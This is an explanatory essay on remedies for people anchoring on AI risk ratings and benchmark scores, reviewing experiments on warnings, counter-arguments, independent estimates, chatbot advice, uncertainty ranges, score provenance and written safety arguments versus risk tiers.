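A good remedy for anchoring reduces a rating's excess influence but still lets people learn from the rating. Nobody would be better informed if developers and evaluators stopped publishing ratings, and some of the best-tested remedies can reduce learning as well as anchoring. The evidence comes mostly from experiments on cars, staff appraisals and official statistics, so the value of these remedies for AI ratings is an inference.

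### Warnings and rewards

The simplest remedy is to warn readers that a rating may sway them. Timothy Wilson and colleagues tried this in 1996. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) reports that Wilson's participants anchored just as strongly after learning about the bias and the direction in which it would push them. To correct for an anchor, people also need to know how far it has moved them, which they can't observe in themselves.

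A prize for the best estimate did not help Wilson's participants either. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether much larger rewards would work. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi tasks that reveal anchoring and three other biases, and raised the reward a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. The students spent 40% longer on their answers, but the answers improved very slightly or not at all.

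A warning adds only a sentence to a system card, so including one does little harm, but it probably won't reduce anchoring much.

### Listing reasons against the rating

Asking people why the anchor might be wrong has worked better. In a study by Mussweiler and Strack, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 experienced mechanics and car dealers, and told each of them that he thought it should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks. The experts said whether this price was too high or too low, and then valued the car. Before half of them gave a value, the experimenter also mentioned that a friend considered the price too high (or too low), and asked them what argued against the price.

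*Designing to Debias*, by Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, tested a written exercise to reduce anchoring among 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. Participants rated a fictional employee after seeing a high or low anchor, and set a deadline for answering citizens' emails. Some first wrote two reasons why the anchor was inappropriate.

| Judgment | Gap between high-anchor and low-anchor groups | Gap after listing reasons |
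|---|---|---|
| Value of the car | 1,043 marks | 347 marks |
| Employee's rating out of 100 | 18.6 points | 9.8 points |
| Deadline for answering emails | 20.0 days | 13.8 days |

Listing reasons reduced the gap by one to two thirds. For the car, the anchoring index (using averages) fell from 0.47 to 0.16. But Nagtegaal and colleagues cite research on hindsight bias in which listing two reasons helped and listing ten did not. People who struggle to find a tenth objection may conclude that the figure was right.

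Some of the improvement may have come from the question itself, which revealed whether the anchor was too high or too low. The mechanics also heard about a friend's opinion, which was a second hint about the price.

Mussweiler and Strack's other experiment shows a more serious drawback. They asked 31 students to compare Chancellor Helmut Kohl's chance of winning the next German election with 20% or 80%, figures they said they had picked at random, and then to estimate it. Students who listed three reasons why Kohl would win gave higher estimates, and those who listed three reasons why he would lose gave lower ones, whichever anchor they had seen. The gap between the anchors did not shrink significantly, but with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a reduction.

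If that result is right, listing reasons offsets the anchor but doesn't remove it. A legislator who writes down two reasons why "Critical" overstates a model's danger will probably lower their estimate even if the rating was accurate. Asking for one reason why the rating may be too high and one why it may be too low would be safer, but these experiments did not include that version.

### Judging before seeing the rating

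If people record an estimate before seeing the rating, the rating cannot influence that estimate. In three psychology experiments, people who saw an adviser's estimate before making their own gave supposedly independent estimates that were closer to the adviser's than those of people who saw it afterwards. Those who saw it first were also more confident that the adviser was right, apparently because they mistook the adviser's influence for agreement.

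The order doesn't always have this effect. In the five studies of *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015), people who saw the advice first adjusted away from it and were less likely to end up close to it than people who had already made an estimate. Recording a judgment first can also make people too attached to it. Yaniv et al. considered whether a prior opinion might hamper the use of advice, and people do seem to weigh outside opinions more evenly when they have none of their own. This is a drawback because people already give good advice too little weight on average.

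Withholding a developer's rating until readers have made their own estimate suits outside reviewers better than the public, who usually see the rating in a headline. A developer could send reviewers its raw data, wait for them to record an estimate with a range, and only then send its own report. Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports currently receive the company's conclusion along with its evidence. People seeking advice sometimes make the same mistake. According to *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025), advice improves accuracy most when advisers judge independently, but people who ask for it sometimes reveal their preliminary conclusions.

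A recorded estimate would also let outsiders see how much the report changed the reviewer's estimate. Suppose a reviewer estimates from the data that AI progress has sped up by a factor of 2.3, then reads the developer's figure of 1.7 and settles on 2.0. The reviewer has moved halfway to the developer's figure, a weight of advice of 0.5, and can explain which new fact justified the change. The procedure would take extra time, and the developer would still choose which data to send.

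### Asking a language model

Readers can also ask an AI system for help. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which studies how people make decisions, tested this in August 2025. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States answered questions designed to reveal several biases. One group had no AI, a second could choose to consult a version of Google's Gemini, and a third had to consult it before answering. A fourth had to consult a version that BIT had instructed to ask questions that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

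In the anchoring test, participants said whether the number of babies born in the United States each day was above or below an anchor, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated the number. BIT told them it had generated the anchor at random. Among participants without AI, the higher anchor raised the median estimate by about 24,000, an anchoring index of 0.48. Among those who had to consult the ordinary model, it raised the median by only about 2,000.

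This is a very large reduction, but it may not carry over to AI danger. The number of births, about 9,900 a day, is a well-known statistic, and the model was free to give its best guess, so participants could copy a good answer. No model can look up the chance that an AI system will cause a disaster. The reflective version is a closer comparison because it had to help people without supplying the number, and it did not significantly reduce anchoring.

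The ordinary model reduced two other biases. Without it, people were 29 percentage points more likely to keep a worse meeting room if they had paid $300 for it than if they had paid $30. With the model, the difference was 16 points. The model also reduced the tendency to abandon a good driving route after one unlucky trip from 32 points to 10. But it made people more susceptible to a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look attractive. In BIT's own trials, the model sometimes identified the decoy correctly but then recommended the option the decoy was meant to promote.

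BIT later gave participants new decoy and spending questions without AI, and those who had used AI earlier did no better than the others. Uneven drop-out also weakens the results. About 94% of the group without AI finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the ordinary model and 65% of those with the reflective one. BIT calculated that in the worst case, some of its findings could shrink substantially or reverse.

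Another problem is that a chatbot asked about a risk tier may repeat the developer's rating as if it were a second opinion.

### Ranges and several measures

Publishers can give a range to show how uncertain a figure is, and readers should then give less weight to less certain figures. In five experiments with 5,780 people, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found little reason for publishers to fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them credibility.

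In the first experiment, people read an official figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Some also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.5 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The range made practically no difference to trust in the people who had produced the number. In an experiment on the BBC News website, a range did not significantly reduce trust. The results for immigration figures did not depend on people's attitudes to immigration. In a survey experiment with 10,519 people, a range may have slightly lowered trust in COVID-19 statistics (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021).

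These results are more reassuring for publishers than for readers, because readers ought to trust a number less when it is very uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues also tried ranges half as wide and twice as wide. People noticed the range, but its width did not significantly affect how uncertain they thought the number was. METR's first interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from under 2 hours to over 20, might therefore make readers only a little more cautious than an interval from 4 to 6 hours would.

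Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people can't tell whether a range is wide without some context. METR could provide that context by adding that the true horizon might be less than half the estimate or more than four times as long. Calling the figure "estimated" would not be enough, since that word alone did not make people think a number was less certain. These experiments measured trust, not how far people's judgments moved towards the number, so the effect of ranges on anchoring is still unknown.

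A publisher could also give the range without a central estimate, so people would have no single number to repeat. This format lowered trust in unemployment figures by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Journalists could also quote whichever end of the range they liked, such as "up to 20 hours".

Publishing several measures is also meant to reduce anchoring. METR could print the 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.5 in equally large type, so that readers see "nearly five hours" beside "under half an hour". But different readers might still anchor on different figures, as the students in Imhoff and Nickolaus's sentencing experiment seemed to do. Extra measures also give companies more chances to pick a flattering result, unless the publisher commits to a fixed set in advance.

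### Who produced the score, and who confirmed it

Readers can judge a score's reliability better if they know where it came from. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a public tool that brings together about 102,000 results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks. Each result comes with four kinds of information:

- whether the source published the settings needed to repeat the test
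- how completely the benchmark is documented
- who reported the score, whether anyone else did, and what risks the benchmark carries
- whether scores from different sources or test set-ups are comparable

Under provenance, the tool labels a result as reported by the model's developer, an outside party or a collaboration, and marks cases where more than one party has reported a score.

Such cases are rare. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. That party was often an outsider rather than the developer, but either way readers had no second result to compare. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. These cases may not be typical, but they suggest that a score can depend a good deal on who runs the test. Developers also documented their results less well than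 outsiders did. For 180 combinations that both had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while outsiders supplied about 17% of them on average.

Reuel and colleagues avoid creating another tier by assigning no grades or pass marks. However, they flag differences above 5% on every benchmark, without accounting for random variation in scores. People they interviewed liked the cards, but no experiment has shown that the cards change how much a score influences readers.

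Research on conflicts of interest gives some reason to doubt that disclosure helps. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from better-informed advisers. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. As a result, the advisers earned more with disclosure than without it, and the guessers earned less.

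In a later experiment, people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) explains that this worked only under nearly perfect conditions. People had to receive both pieces of advice at once, each labelled as conflicted or unbiased, and the conflicted advice had to be obviously biased. A note that "the developer reported this score" may therefore achieve little unless an independent score appears next to it, and most results have no independent score.

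Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make people more likely to follow bad advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which advisers stood to gain if people chose the worse of two prize draws. Among people who received the bad advice, 52% followed it when they didn't know about the adviser's interest, and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. Those who were told trusted the advice less but felt awkward about implying that the adviser was corrupt. A legislator reading a web page is unlikely to feel this pressure, though an evaluator working in a developer's offices might. The effect was much weaker when an outside source revealed the conflict privately, which is an argument for having someone other than the developer label the scores.

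Other experiments cited by Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that disclosure works better when people can punish biased advisers or learn from many rounds of feedback. Developers publish often enough for readers to learn whose capability scores are reliable, but readers will get no such feedback on estimates of catastrophe.

### Matching the claim to the test

Even an accurate score from an independent source can lead readers to the wrong conclusion about danger. To address this problem, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) want policymakers to ask what someone is claiming about an AI system, what the test measured, and whether the two match (*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief).

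Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get about 65% right. The brief considers three claims that someone might base on a high score:

- The model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. GPQA mostly supports this claim.
- The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. This needs more evidence, such as open-ended questions and tests in medicine or engineering.
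- The model has a general ability to reason. GPQA largely fails to support this, since it contains no logic puzzles or philosophical arguments, and nobody has shown that it measures the same ability as tests that do.

Salaudeen and colleagues describe their scoring of these claims as subjective, but the ranking is hard to dispute. The claim that a model is dangerous because it could help someone make a biological weapon goes further still, and would need evidence about practical laboratory work, the model's safeguards and the people likely to use it.

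The three questions mainly help readers avoid bad reasoning, which is a separate problem from anchoring. They might also reduce anchoring, because anchors have less effect when they measure something other than the quantity people are judging. A reader who has just noticed that GPQA measures answers to science questions may be less inclined to treat a score of 90% as a measure of danger. This is a guess, because the brief reports no experiment on readers.

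Working through the questions takes time and some technical knowledge. Salaudeen and colleagues want developers to do part of this work. Before anyone deploys an AI system in a critical field such as healthcare, its developer would state which claims its tests support and why.

### Tiers or written arguments

A more radical change would be to replace tiers with written arguments for safety, as Anthropic has partly done in planning for future models. Such an argument explains why a system is safe enough for a particular use and gives evidence for each step. A developer might argue that its model can write attack code but that monitoring would catch nearly everyone who tried to use it for that. A critic can then accept the claim about the code and challenge the one about monitoring, whereas a tier label such as "Critical" doesn't show which assumption to challenge.

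Written arguments still end in a conclusion, and "the risk is very low" can be an anchor too. A one-sided argument might influence readers more than a number does. In the experiment on Kohl's chances, listing reasons for or against his victory separated the groups' estimates by 0.97 standard deviations, while the high and low anchors separated them by 0.65. The students came up with their own reasons, and reading someone else's may have less effect. But a developer that publishes 186 pages on why its models are safe gives readers many more reasons on one side than the other. Publishing an outside critic's case alongside it would help, though readers would have even more to read.

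There is a strong case for keeping simple tiers. A company can define a tier and its precautions before it knows which model will reach that tier or how much money a delay would cost. It writes a safety argument, by contrast, when the model is nearly ready and everyone involved wants to release it. A clever team can make a plausible argument for almost any decision, but would find it hard to hide that it hadn't installed a safeguard it promised.

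Tiers are also easier to enforce when they come with a fixed list of controls. A court or regulator deciding whether a developer's argument is "strong" will need experts, who may disagree and will usually know less than the developer. Two companies' arguments may rest on different assumptions and cover different harms, which would make them hard for a hospital to compare when choosing between the companies' models. Bond investors faced a similar difficulty, and private funds used credit ratings more after Congress ordered agencies to remove them from federal rules.

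Most people will never read a safety argument. All the policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical results. If nobody publishes a simple rating, these readers will rely on a headline, a lobbyist or last year's benchmark score, whereas a tier at least gives the public a visible threshold to debate.

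A fairly reliable rating can do more good than harm even to readers who anchor on it quite badly. The imaginary legislator who moved from 10% to 40%, when the evidence justified 25%, ended up 15 points too high, but would have stayed 15 points too low by ignoring the developer's estimate. Under the assumptions of the weighting formula, a numerical rating improves a reader's accuracy on average as long as the reader moves less than twice as far as they should. Roughly the same reasoning applies to tiers.

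These are good reasons to keep tiers for deciding when precautions become compulsory, but weaker reasons to use a tier as the main description of a model's danger, because a single word can't convey the safeguards, the uncertainty or the differences between models in the same tier. Developers could print a short explanation wherever the tier appears, with a link to the full argument and the strongest criticism of it. For an invented model, the explanation might read: "This model is rated Critical in cybersecurity, based on what it can do without safeguards. Our own tests support this rating, but no outside evaluator has confirmed it." Journalists could still quote the tier and leave out the explanation.
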